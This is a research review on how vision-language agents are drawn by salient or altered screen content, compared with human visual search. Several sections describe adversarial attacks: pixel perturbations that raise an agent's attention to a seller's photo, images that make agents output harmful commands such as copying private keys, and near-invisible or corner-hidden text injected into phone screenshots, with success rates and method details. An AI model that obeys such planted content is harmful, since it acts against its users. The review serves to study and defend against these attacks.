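Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed three models a grid of eight products and randomised the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges. All three models favoured the top row, but they favoured different columns. They still favoured certain positions when the researchers replaced the page with a text list that had no images, so position matters even without a visual layout. The preferred position also depends on the model version, since an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top.

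The badges had opposite effects depending on their wording. For a product that a model would otherwise choose 10% of the time, a "Sponsored" badge lowered the rate to 8–9%, while an "Overall Pick" badge raised it to 20–43%. Both effects persisted in the text list, so they don't depend on how the badges look. If badges worked mainly by standing out, the "Sponsored" badge should have raised the rate too.

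#### More attractive pictures

*Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) tested how nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, chose between versions of the same picture of a product, house, hotel or job candidate. An image generator had made some versions more appealing while keeping the main subject recognisable. A single edit raised the probability that a model would choose a picture by 20 to 40 percentage points, more than doubling it in several settings.

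The changes also affected people. In online experiments, a total of 154 participants chose the original picture about 30% of the time and the edited one 56 to 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

These results don't isolate salience, because the successful edits also changed what the pictures suggested. The edits added plants and warm lighting to hotels and put job candidates in formal clothes. A model may pick the candidate in a suit because of what the suit suggests about the person, even if the suit barely stands out.

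### Why a named target can hide the effect of salience

Appearance strongly affected what the shopping agents chose, while random icons drew almost no clicks in the decoy study. One difference is that the shopping agents could choose any item, whereas the models in the decoy study had to find a particular element.

Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, compared searching with free viewing using 4,887 photographs. Two models listed where they would look to find a named object or, for free viewing, to remember the scene. Zhang turned the answers into maps and compared them with maps of where people looked. For photographs that contained the object, Qwen3-VL-32B's search map had an average correlation of 0.73 with the map of people searching for it and 0.15 with the map of people viewing freely. Its free-viewing map correlated more strongly with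 the free viewers' map (0.48) than with the searchers' map (0.35).

The model's reasoning also contained more language about visual prominence during free viewing and more about the target during search. Zhang found a weaker version of the same pattern in both models' attention scores. This suggests that naming a target increases the influence of relevance and reduces that of salience.

A simple calculation shows that salience could seem to vanish even if its weight stayed the same. Suppose that an agent chooses among items according to their priority, P, and that the probability of clicking item i is

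$$\Pr(i) = \frac{e^{P_i}}{\sum_j e^{P_j}}$$

This is the same softmax formula, applied to choices instead of attention. Allouah and colleagues used a model of the same form to estimate the effects of badges and position.

Imagine a screen with eight icons. An ordinary icon has a priority of 0, a named target has 6, and resembling the target adds 4. Being salient always adds 1. These values are only an illustration, but they give the following click rates for the decoy:

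| Situation | Plain decoy | Salient decoy |
|---|---|---|
| No named target | 12.5% | 28% |
| Named target, unrelated decoy | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Named target, decoy resembles it | 12% | 27% |

Salience more than doubles the decoy's click rate in every row. The increase is hard to see in the middle row because the target gets nearly all the clicks whether or not the decoy is salient. The near-zero result for random icons is therefore compatible with a real effect of salience that would show only when the decoy is also relevant or the agent has no fixed target.

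This would mean that making a decoy conspicuous helps an attacker if the decoy is relevant, but hardly at all if it is irrelevant. Agents would also be more vulnerable on vague tasks, such as "find me a good hotel", than on precise ones.

### Irrelevant content in visual reasoning

Studies of visual reasoning show another way distractors can do harm. Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, added one to four irrelevant objects to photographs and mathematical diagrams. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and sampled five answers to each question to compare longer and shorter reasoning about the same problem.

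Visual distractors made the models less accurate without making them reason for much longer. Accuracy fell further when there were more distractors or larger ones. In colour-singleton experiments, by contrast, the singleton typically slows people down but seldom changes their answer. The comparison is loose, because the tasks and measures differ. Still, a developer couldn't rely on unusually long reasoning as a sign that something on the screen had distracted a model.

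The meaning of the distractor also mattered. When the models had to classify the main object in a photograph, a bird cage did little or no harm beside a bird. Objects associated with a different category, such as a bird cage beside a vehicle, did the most harm. The models seem to have treated the extra object as evidence about the answer. But relevance doesn't always make a distractor worse. In the mathematical problems, unrelated tables did more harm than extra geometric figures. Bae and colleagues suggest that the tables were unusual enough in that setting to cause confusion.

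Words inside the image acted much like visual distractors. When the researchers instead added irrelevant sentences to the question, the models reasoned for longer and became less accurate. In *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models on science questions with irrelevant material in the text or the image. Textual distractions generally reduced performance more than visual ones, although some models, including o4-mini, were more robust than others.

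These results show that the meaning of irrelevant content can change a model's answer, though they don't measure where a model would click. They are another reason not to attribute every successful decoy to its appearance.

### Words against colours

In the Stroop task, a person has to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as RED printed in blue. The word slows people down and makes them more likely to get the colour wrong. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave models a version with ten words in ten colours, which produced 90 images where the word and the ink disagreed.

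The first test used CLIP, an older model that scores how well a caption fits an image. When the captions named possible words, CLIP picked the right one for 98% of the images whose word and ink colour conflicted. When the captions named possible ink colours, it was right for only about 20%.

The bias persisted when the researchers changed the size and weight of the letters and reduced their contrast with the background, as long as the word stayed legible. Lower contrast should have weakened the bias if it depended on how strongly the letters stood out. When the researchers scrambled the letters into nonsense words, CLIP chose the ink colour about 78% of the time, so the word's meaning seems to have caused most of the interference.

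Most of the models that write their own answers also tended to report the word, but this evidence is weaker because the main question, what colour the word was, could reasonably mean the colour that the word names. With a clearer question about the ink, Qwen2-VL-7B was right for 60% of the conflicting images. Telling it to ignore the written word lowered this to 31%, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to the word. Across nine further wordings, its accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. All these models are several generations old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

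The Stroop task shows how easily a word's meaning can interfere with naming its colour, even when people are asked only about the colour. It does not test capture, because the word and its colour belong to the same item.

### A proposed experiment

None of these studies varies salience and relevance independently while the agent looks for a named target. The design proposed below would do so using decoys without text.

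An agent sees a grid of 8, 16 or 24 icons and has to click the target, which the instruction identifies by its function, such as taking a photograph. Another icon is a decoy, which has either a unique colour or the same colour as all the others. The decoy is either unrelated to the target, similar to it in outline, or different in outline but similar in function. The researchers would rotate the colours and positions, and keep the screenshot the same size so that the number of vision tokens doesn't change.

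They would also have to fix the set of decoys before testing any model, since picking the most successful ones would bring back the selection problem in the icon study. The main explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Salient, unrelated decoy | Plain decoy that resembles the target | Effect of more icons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience alone | Draws clicks | Draws no more clicks than an ordinary icon | The salient decoy keeps drawing clicks |
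| Relevance alone | Draws no more clicks than an ordinary icon | Draws clicks | Making the decoy salient changes nothing at any set size |
| Both together | Draws few clicks | Draws clicks, and more if it is also salient | Salience may matter more as the target gets harder to find |

Comparing similarity in outline with similarity in function would show what makes a decoy look relevant to the agent. If only icons with a similar outline draw clicks, the agent is probably confusing shapes. If icons with a similar function draw clicks too, it is responding to meaning.

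The number of screens needed to detect an effect of salience depends heavily on the decoy. With the illustrative values above, salience raises the click rate for a decoy that resembles the target from 12% to 27%. About 110 screens per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. For an unrelated decoy, detecting the rise from 0.2% to 0.7% would take about 4,000 screens per condition. A study with a few hundred screens could easily miss a real effect of salience on unrelated decoys.

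Researchers would also need to check that the model can pick out the decoy as the odd icon. Dahou and colleagues found that models often fail to name the feature that sets an item apart, so it would be better to ask the model where the odd icon is than how it differs. If the model can't locate the icon, the lack of clicks is weak evidence that the agent can resist salient items.

People could do the same task. In *App icon similarity and its impact on visual search efficiency* (Trapp and Wienrich, 2018), 18 people looked for an app icon among 8, 16 or 24 icons on a touchscreen. When the target differed in colour from all the others, each extra icon added 6 to 13 ms to the search. When other icons shared its colour, each extra icon added 38 to 75 ms, and the increase was largest when all the icons were similar in colour. In the proposed displays, the target shares its colour with other icons,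 so people should find it slowly but still detect a uniquely coloured decoy quickly. This gives a salient decoy a fair chance to interfere, especially on the screens with the most icons.

For models with public weights, the researchers could record attention scores as well as clicks. A salient but unrelated icon might draw a large share of a model's attention and still get no clicks.

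## Can an image that looks ordinary to people capture an agent's attention?

An image can look ordinary to people and still draw an agent to it. Seip and Hein changed the pixels of one product photo in an online shop, and they expect the change to be too slight for shoppers to notice. Agents chose that product in 83.7% of trials, compared with 20.7% with the original photo. The change therefore tests whether an item has to stand out at all (claim 3).

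### Concentrating attention on one photo

The test shop showed five products in a row, such as five pairs of sports shoes, with names and sizes but no prices. The agent had to pick one product of a given type, so all five were acceptable. The attacker was a dishonest seller who controlled only one photo, which covered 6.7% of the page.

Because the seller doesn't know where the photo will appear, there is no single click position to aim for. Seip and Hein's method, PRAC (preference redirection via attention concentration), instead increases the share of visual attention that goes to the photo while the model writes its answer. For one token t of the answer and one attention head, that share is

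$$R = \frac{\sum_{j \in P} \alpha_{tj}}{\sum_{j \in V} \alpha_{tj}}$$

where α is the attention score, P is the set of vision tokens that cover the photo, and V is the set of all vision tokens in the screenshot.

Suppose a head places 30% of its weight on the screenshot and the rest on text. If 2% is on the photo, R is 2/30, or 0.067, which equals the photo's share of the page. If the altered pixels raise the photo's weight to 6% and the screenshot's total stays at 30%, R rises to 0.2.

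PRAC maximises the average logarithm of R over many heads, layers and answer tokens. Using the logarithm favours a moderate increase in many heads over a large increase in a few. Suppose R starts at 0.067 in each of two heads. Raising it to 0.4 in one head gives a plain average of 0.23, while raising it to 0.2 in both gives only 0.2. But the average logarithm is higher when both are raised, at −1.61 compared with −1.81.

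The researchers calculate how R would change if each colour value in the photo were slightly higher or lower. They then move all the values a little in the direction that helps the attack, and repeat this many times. A value that starts at 120 always stays between 112 and 128. They average over all five positions and keep changing the competing products so that the photo works wherever it appears. The attacker needs the model's weights because the calculation runs backwards through the whole model.

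On average, the photo's share of visual attention rose from 6.4% to 21.2%. That is a large increase for one photo, but almost four-fifths of the attention still went to the rest of the page.

### How often agents chose the altered product

Seip and Hein altered 40 product photos for each of four open models. They tested each photo in every position, with different competitors, and under five system prompts, which are the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The table shows how often the agent chose the seller's product, averaged over the prompts:

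| Model | Original photo | PRAC | Direct attack | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 20.3% | 88.7% | 51.1% | 40.4% |
| GLM-4.6V | 22.9% | 79.3% | 57.8% | 41.1% |
| Kimi-VL | 19.0% | 97.7% | 81.2% | 22.6% |
| EvoCUA | 20.8% | 69.1% | 54.5% | 38.0% |
| Average | 20.7% | 83.7% | 61.1% | 35.5% |

The direct attack has the same pixel limit as PRAC, but it is meant to make the model write a particular recommendation. PRAC did better with every model, which suggests that attention is a useful target. This result doesn't show whether attention scores explain a model's decisions in general.

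The 20.7% for the original photos reflects position bias rather than random choice among five products. When the prompt asked only for an action, without reasoning, Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL almost always took the first product in the row. Each product was first in a fifth of the trials, so each scored about 20%. The altered photos largely overcame this bias. Kimi-VL chose them in 98.9% of the action-only trials.

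The visible label read "Choose this product" and appeared in a pale box at the top of the photo. Its letters were about 15 pixels high on the page, an ordinary size for web text. Seip and Hein included it only for comparison. The label had some effect on three of the models and little on Kimi-VL, which mostly kept choosing the first product.

Comparing the three words with the pixel changes shows that a change people would notice immediately can affect a model much less than one they would probably miss. Another attack in the study used an image generator to redraw the photo, often with a visibly unnatural result, and agents chose those products only 17.6% of the time. These results don't show that words are generally weaker than pixel changes. The pixel changes were computed separately for each model and photo, while the three words were the same everywhere, and the pop-ups that named the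 user's task and gave a position to click drew clicks on 86% of steps.

Seip and Hein's main result leaves out trials in which the agent chose nothing, for example because it scrolled down to look for more products. For EvoCUA under two of the prompts, this exclusion removed 38% of the trials with original photos and 30% of those with altered ones. If every excluded trial had gone against the attack, its advantage under those prompts would vanish. In every other combination of model and prompt style, the advantage would still be at least 27 percentage points.

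The argument that people won't notice the changes depends on how tightly each pixel's change is limited, and a smaller limit weakens the attack. When Seip and Hein halved the limit to 4 steps out of 255, Qwen3-VL chose the altered product in 36 to 64% of trials, depending on the prompt style, compared with 86 to 99% for the same 12 products at the full limit. They hadn't adjusted the method to the smaller limit, so an attacker who did so might recover some of the lost success rate.

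### From five products to eight

Seip and Hein repeated the attack on a copy of an accommodation-booking site that showed eight listings. Agents chose the target listing in 50.5% of trials with the altered photo and 11.2% with the original. If the altered photo popped out like a red T, three more competitors should have made little difference to how easily the model detected it. The drop from 83.7% to 50.5% could therefore be read as evidence against claim 1.

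But the number of options was only one of several differences. Each altered photo covered 4.9% of the page instead of 6.7%. The listings showed prices, ratings, locations and room types, which gave the agent other reasons to choose one. The listings were also in two rows instead of one, and 10 listings were altered, compared with 40 products.

More competitors would also take some choices away from a photo whose pull on the model hadn't changed at all. In the softmax formula for choices, a product that wins 83.7% of the time against four equal competitors must have about 20.5 times the weight of each one, since 20.5/(20.5 + 4) is 0.837. Against seven competitors, the same product would win 20.5/27.5 of the time, or about 75%. The same calculation for each model gives these predictions:

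| Model | Five products | Predicted for eight | Observed for eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 88.7% | 82% | 89.4% |
| GLM-4.6V | 79.3% | 69% | 25.5% |
| Kimi-VL | 97.7% | 96% | 54.1% |
| EvoCUA | 69.1% | 56% | 33.0% |

Qwen3-VL's result matched the pop-out prediction, but the other three models fell far below it. All four faced the same number of competitors, so that number can't fully explain the difference. GLM-4.6V may have given more weight to prices and ratings, or the smaller photo may have affected it less. A proper test would vary only the number of products on a single site, keeping the size of the photos and the information beside them fixed.

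### Which models the attack reaches

An attacker may not need the weights of the agent's own model, because many companies build agents by training an open model further. Seip and Hein took photos computed for Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.6V and tested them on four fine-tuned versions of these models, without using the fine-tuned weights. On three, the altered photos worked almost exactly as well as on the original model. On the fourth, Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2, the selection rate fell from 94.4% to 57.8% with prompts that asked for reasoning and from 80.8% to 35.0% with action-only prompts. Both rates are still well above the 20% for unaltered photos. Further training can evidently weaken the attack, but developers can't rely on it to do so.

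Larger models were only modestly less vulnerable. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL chose the altered product in 72 to 80% of trials. The newer Qwen3.5-9B chose it in about 67%, although only a quarter of its layers use the softmax attention that PRAC was designed to exploit.

A real seller wouldn't know which model a customer's agent runs on. Seip and Hein therefore computed a single photo against Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL together, which cost between 5 and 24 percentage points compared with a photo made for one model. They then tried these photos on two proprietary models:

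| Model | Original photo | Altered photo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 21.0–23.7% | 24.5–25.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 20.5–23.5% | 17.6–19.1% |

The ranges cover the three prompt styles. Gemini chose the altered product slightly more often and GPT-5.4-nano slightly less often, so there is no sign of a useful attack on either. The researchers picked these small models to match the size of the open ones, so the result is little evidence of how the companies' larger models would respond. Compressing the photo again also removes most of the attack's effect unless the attacker has prepared for it, which matters for real shops.

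A red T pops out for almost anyone who can see red, whereas the altered photo works on the models the attacker computed it for and on closely related models.

### Images that dictate an action

PRAC makes a model favour one acceptable product over another. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) tried to make an agent do something unrelated to its task. They altered about a seventh of the screen, either in the desktop wallpaper or in a picture in a social media post, so that the model would write out a short harmful program they had chosen. One program filled the computer's storage or memory with junk, and the other opened a pornographic website.

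The calculation resembles PRAC's, but it maximises the probability of one exact text. The researchers counted a success only when the model's output matched that text completely. They used an agent for Windows built on Llama 3.2 Vision, in which a separate program, the screen parser, marks and describes the buttons before the model sees the screen. These are the success rates when the model sampled its answers with ordinary randomness, with ranges where the two harmful programs differed:

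| Altered region computed for | Tested on | Wallpaper | Social media post |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task and one screen | The same task and screen | 100% | 100% |
| One task and one screen | New tasks, same screen | 33–66% | 31–46% |
| One task and one screen | Same task, new screens | 0% | 0% |
| 12 tasks and 12 screens | New tasks and new screens | 89–90% | 75–84% |
| 12 tasks and 12 screens | New tasks, new screens and a new parser | 24–36% | 29–71% |

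The third row is the most informative for the comparison with pop-out. The attack failed completely when the altered region stayed in the same place but its surroundings changed, for example because the desktop icons had moved. A red T would still pop out if someone rearranged the black Ts around it, but the altered region evidently worked only in combination with the rest of the screen. Computing it for many screens at once made it far more robust.

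One altered wallpaper worked at least nine times out of ten on the three Llama models it was computed for, but it failed on a fourth model from the same series.

Aichberger and colleagues also tested whether the attack worked in the middle of a task. They asked the agent to summarise the latest posts on a social media site, let it navigate there itself, and then showed it a page containing the altered picture. The attack succeeded in 69 to 72% of cases on pages they had used to calculate the alterations and 38 to 45% on new pages. They didn't measure attention, so their results show that an image can redirect an agent's actions, but not how much the model attended to the image.

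#### From the model's text to a real effect

A model can write a harmful command that the agent never carries out. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore scored three stages separately: whether the model's text contained the attacker's command, whether the agent's software turned that text into the intended action, and whether the action changed the computer as intended. The changes included copying a private key, editing a configuration file and stopping a service.

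They placed an altered image on a copy of a technical blog and on a project page, and ran 15 harmful goals with four harmless user tasks on five models. That makes 120 cases for each model and 600 altogether:

| Model | Command in the text | Action recognised | Computer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
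| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% | 25.0% | 0% |
| All | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

UI-TARS was the most vulnerable model judged by its text alone, and the safest judged only by what happened on the computer. Its text always contained the command, but in live use it clicked in the wrong places or repeated itself. These mistakes protected it, much as mistakes seemed to protect GPT-4.1 from pop-ups in *RiOSWorld*, so a more capable agent with the same weakness would be in more danger.

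Some successful attacks would be hard for a user to notice. In one run, the agent opened a terminal, ran the harmful command, and then went back to its assigned software installation. Checking whether the agent finished its work wouldn't reveal the attack.

The figures should be read with caution because all four harmless tasks involved opening a terminal, which is also the first step of every attack. The agents were therefore already closer to the harmful action than an agent booking a hotel would be. Liu and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether the first column comes from live runs or saved screenshots. If it comes from saved screenshots, part of the drop to the second column reflects the difference between a saved page and a live one, and less of it is due to the software that interprets the model's text.

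The altered image was also easier to notice than a PRAC photo. Its colour values could change by about 32 steps out of 255, four times PRAC's limit, and it measured 700 by 500 pixels. People might well see an odd texture in it. Random patterns of the same size did not reliably trigger the command, so the odd texture alone didn't produce the effect.

The attack also depended on the image's exact position. In a separate test, the altered image put the command into the model's text in 11 of 12 attempts at its original position, but in none of 96 attempts across eight nearby positions. In visual search, by contrast, people find a lone red item wherever it is. PRAC photos also worked in every position, but only because Seip and Hein had included every position in the calculation.

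### Text that people can hardly see

Hidden text is a simpler way to show a model something people miss, and it doesn't require access to the model's weights. In July, Antipov (2026), in *Прозрачность 2% — и телефон взломан* ("2% opacity and the phone is hacked"), reported that a nearly transparent message on an Android screen could make an AI assistant obey a hacker, but the research behind the story supports a narrower claim.

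In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) assumed that the user had installed a malicious app with permission to draw over other apps. The app overlaid a faint sentence on the screen at 2% to 20% opacity. Black text at 2% opacity on a white background changes each colour value by about 5 out of 255, which is less than PRAC's limit. A screenshot records that difference exactly, even if a person can't see it.

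Six models tried to read the sentence 20 times at each of five opacities. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V read it every time. The worst result was 18 out of 20, from a small phone model at 2% opacity.

The sentence was neutral and gave no instruction, so the test measured reading rather than instruction-following. Zhang and colleagues do describe one demonstration in which hidden text changed what an agent did. A fake system notice made the agent wait before taking its next screenshot, which gave the malicious app time for a second attack. They give no success rate for that step.

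The evidence that people can't see the text is also indirect. It comes from a 1968 vision study that measured how well people detect faint striped patterns, not from phone users looking at these screens. The researchers themselves describe text at 20% opacity as faintly visible on close inspection.

Another of their tests avoids this doubt by using text that nobody could see on the phone. Many phones have rounded corners, but a screenshot is a full rectangle, so it includes a few pixels that the physical screen never shows. The researchers put a short command in those pixels, and all five agents they tested recognised it. Again, the test measured only whether the agents recognised the words, not whether they followed them.

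*When Agents See Differently* (2026), which describes a similar attack on mobile agents, reports that agents working from screenshots can easily overlook small or transparent items. Its attack therefore places low-contrast text in empty parts of the background, where nothing competes with it. Clutter may hide faint text from a model as well as from a person, but neither study tested this by varying the amount of clutter.

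### Does an item have to stand out to people?

The altered photos and the hidden text show that an item can affect an agent without being salient to people. The 1998 program's salience map would probably score an altered product photo almost the same as the original, because a 3% change in a colour value is tiny compared with the contrast at the edge of a dark shoe on a white page. Yet the model gave the altered photo about three times as much attention and usually chose it. Claim 3 is therefore false if it means that only things people would notice can capture an agent.

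Making an item stand out visibly can still help an attacker. A green background made one model almost three times as likely to click a product, and the PRAC results don't contradict this. Attackers can influence an agent in more than one way, and only some of these are visible to people.

It is also possible that the altered photo stands out to the model. The pixel changes might give the photo's vision tokens some unusual property that the other photos lack, making it a singleton in a feature that people can't perceive. Seip and Hein's results can't rule this out, because the page never had more than one altered photo.

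Putting two altered photos among the five products would help show whether an altered photo attracts the agent by itself or because it is the odd one out. If each altered photo has 20.5 times the weight of an ordinary one, the agent should choose one of the two 41/44 of the time, or about 93%. If being the odd one out matters, the second altered photo should weaken the first, just as a second red T lowers the score of both in the salience map. The agent would then choose one of the pair less than 93% of the time, and perhaps less often than it chooses a single altered photo.

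The shop experiment also leaves claim 2 open, because every product on the page was a valid answer to the user's request, so the altered photo was never irrelevant to the task. If a user asked for one particular pair of shoes, the agent would have much less freedom, and the altered photo might have as little effect as the random icons in the decoy study. The Windows and *AgentHijack* attacks did pull agents towards actions that nobody had asked for, but they did so by making the model write a specific command. This has no obvious counterpart in visual search, where a red singleton can delay someone who is looking for a circle but can't direct them to a specific next action.

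## How does a model's attention differ from a person's?

A person searching a screen has to choose where to look, while a vision-language model processes the whole screenshot at once. Both can find a red T equally easily but for different reasons, so a finding about human attention may not apply to an agent.

### Sharp vision and shrunken screenshots

People see fine detail only in a small region around the point they are looking at. They find a target more slowly and less accurately the further it is from that point, especially in conjunction searches and crowded displays. Pop-out helps because people can detect a uniquely coloured item in their peripheral vision and then look straight at it.

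A model's vision encoder, the part that first processes the patches of the screenshot, handles the corners as sharply as the centre and does as much work on a blank patch as on a crowded one. In people, a flat search slope suggests that they found the target without checking the items one at a time. A model that answers after a single pass never checks items one at a time, so a flat slope shows only that the other items didn't interfere with finding the target.

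A model can lose fine detail when a large screenshot is shrunk. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) advises developers to shrink screenshots before sending them, and suggests 1,280 by 720 pixels as a starting point for most of the models it covers. Suppose a 4K screen (3,840 by 2,160 pixels) shows letters 18 pixels high and 9 wide. Shrinking the screenshot to 1,280 by 720 divides every length by three, so the letters become 6 pixels high and 3 wide.

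Anthropic counts one vision token for each patch of 28 by 28 pixels. After shrinking, each patch covers 84 by 84 pixels of the original screen. That is room for about 9.3 characters on each of 2.8 lines, so one token has to represent about 26 characters:

| Size of the screenshot | Vision tokens | Height of the letters | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,840 × 2,160 | 10,764 | 18 pixels | about 3 |
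| 2,576 × 1,449 | 4,784 | 12 pixels | about 6 |
| 1,280 × 720 | 1,196 | 6 pixels | about 26 |

The first row is hypothetical, because a full 4K screenshot exceeds the limits. The second is the largest version that Anthropic's resizing rule allows for its higher-resolution models. The same trade-off applies to other companies' models. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6,000 by 6,000 pixel image, which takes up 35,344 patches. GPT-5.6 can process it only after one of the model's settings reduces it to 2,500 patches. OpenAI recommends that setting only for tasks that don't need precise coordinates.

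Shrinking a screenshot affects small print much more than large coloured shapes. A red button 300 pixels wide on the 4K screen is still red and 100 pixels wide at the smallest size in the table. An agent might see the button clearly but be unable to read the word "Sponsored" beside it, so appearance would influence the agent more than it does at full resolution.

Zooming recovers the small print, but the model, like a person, then has to decide where to look before it can see what is there. A conspicuous item might draw the zoom. Researchers could test this by recording which region an agent zooms into first, with and without a salient decoy. This would be closer to an eye-movement experiment than counting reasoning tokens is.

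### When the task takes effect

In many models, the instruction doesn't influence the vision encoder, so the encoder produces the same output for a screenshot whether the user wants to book a flight or buy shoes. This resembles the early parallel stage in Treisman and Gelade's theory. In people, however, goals can change how the brain represents what they see.

A model's task takes effect in its language model, whose layers process the vision tokens together with the words. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) studied how this happens when the words come before the image. They used two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and pictures of a few coloured shapes. A typical question was which shape was above the green square.

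The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from an object's vision tokens whether the prompt referred to that object. In the early layers it did no better than chance, but it peaked in the middle to late layers. When the prompt only described the objects, the classifier stayed at chance in every layer. The model therefore seems to mark the object that matters for the task.

Song and colleagues tested whether the model uses this mark. They averaged the difference between an object's tokens when the prompt referred to it and when it did not, then added that difference to another object's tokens. In one picture with a single green shape, the model counted two green shapes after they added the mark to a blue cross. Such edits changed the answer in about 60% of counting trials and nearly always in the other two tasks. Marks computed from the simple shapes also worked in photographs.

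Several layers after the mark appeared, the model also strengthened its representation of the marked object's colour and shape. When the researchers prevented this by freezing the object's tokens, the model became less confident in the right answer. They tested only colour and shape, mostly in very simple pictures, so the effect may be weaker on a crowded web page.

In the priority formula, the mark would correspond to an item's match with the task. The mark appears late, but this doesn't support Theeuwes's view that goals act too late to prevent capture. An agent can't click until the last layer has finished, so a salient item gains no advantage from being registered first. Looking for the mark on decoys would be more informative. If an icon that resembles the target gets the mark, the model has probably confused the two. If a bright but unrelated icon gets it, salience is affecting what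 the model treats as relevant.

When the screenshot comes before the instruction, the instruction can't affect the image's tokens, only how later words use them. This fits Anthropic's advice to put the instruction first in clicking tasks. But for images in general, Anthropic's *Vision* recommends putting the image first, so the best order depends on the task. In a running agent, the user's instruction normally precedes every screenshot after the first.

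### Do attention scores explain decisions?

Psychologists can't observe attention directly, so they infer it from response times, eye movements and brain signals such as the N2pc. Researchers with access to a model's internals can read every attention score exactly, but they still have to test whether a high score affects the model's output.

The dispute over whether attention scores explain a model's decisions began with models that classify text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if they do, the scores should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing them should change the decision. Neither was reliably true. For film reviews, the scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.37 with a measure of how strongly each word affected the output. In one negative review, the word "waste" got a high score, but the model's classification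 stayed the same when the researchers moved the attention to other words, such as "was".

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a model learns its attention scores together with everything else, so scores imposed afterwards are not a real alternative. They also argued that attention can be one explanation of a decision without being the only one.

To test whether the learned scores contain useful information, they gave the scores to a simpler model that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this model had an F1 score of 0.905 with the learned scores, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with scores from a model trained to make similar predictions with different attention. The learned scores were therefore not arbitrary. But on some other datasets, the original model did almost as well with equal weights, so attention could explain little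 there. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, concluded that attention roughly predicts which inputs matter, but with many exceptions.

One of Jain and Wallace's results suggests a reason for the exceptions. The correlation for film reviews rose to about 0.65 in a model that didn't mix information between words before computing the scores. In the model that did mix it, a high score for one word could partly reflect its neighbours. In a screenshot, too, a vision token has already drawn on other tokens by the middle layers, so a high score for the token at a button's position doesn't reflect only the button.

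Results from later studies of vision-language models are also mixed. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation between how sharply three small models focused their attention and whether their answers were right. Yet covering the highest-scoring 30% of image patches lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in one model and 11.3 in another.

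If the scores matter, covering high-scoring patches should lower accuracy more than covering random ones. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) made that comparison for a model with a component trained to find relevant regions. Covering the highest-scoring regions cut the model's accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while covering the same number of random regions cut it only to 77.7%.

The most direct test is to change the attention scores. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) did this for questions that a model answered correctly only with extra internal reasoning steps. Without those steps, changing how the model spread its attention over the image changed some answers. But even ideal attention restored only 49 to 60% of the correct answers, so something else must account for the rest.

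A model can also attend to the right place and still give the wrong answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Seeing but Not Believing* that deeper layers concentrated on the relevant part of an image even when the model answered wrongly. An agent might likewise attend strongly to the right button but click something else.

The link is closer in models that use attention to choose where to click. *GUI-AIMA* (2025) describes one that weights its attention heads by how useful they are for locating the target. On a test of clicking the right element, it scored 91.0% using only the top 30% of heads and 76.6% using only the bottom 30%. A decoy that captured attention in the top heads of such a model would probably cause a wrong click. *V2P* (2025) identifies distraction by the background as one of two main problems with methods of this kind.

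### High scores on uninformative patches

In some models, the patches with the highest attention scores contain almost nothing of interest. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calls these patches visual attention sinks. The sinks are mostly in the background and get high scores whichever word the model is processing, whether "knife" or "cup". Preventing the model from using them barely changed its performance, while blocking the same number of random patches reduced it significantly.

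A token can have a high attention weight and little effect because the model multiplies the weight by the token's value vector. Suppose an attention sink has 60% of the weight and a value vector of length 0.1, while a button has 10% and a value vector of length 2. The sink contributes 0.06 and the button 0.2, more than three times as much. Sinks probably form because a head's weights have to sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant.

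Language models do the same with text. One token, often the first, gets a high score whatever the text is about. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, found that an image token becomes a sink when its key vector points in nearly the same direction as that text token's key. When they gave eight random image tokens the text token's key, those eight received 91 to 97% of the attention within the image.

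Seven of the ten models studied had strong sinks. In the layer where they were strongest, sinks held 66% of the attention within the image in Qwen3-VL-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B, but only 2% in the older InternVL3-8B. The two InternVL models share a vision encoder but have different language models, so the sinks probably come from the language model.

The researchers then removed the sinks by changing their keys. In the four affected models that use ordinary attention throughout, the freed attention went back to the text token instead of spreading over the image, and accuracy changed by at most three points. The patch with the highest score was never on the object the question was about before the change, but it was on that object in 16 to 72% of images afterwards, depending on the model.

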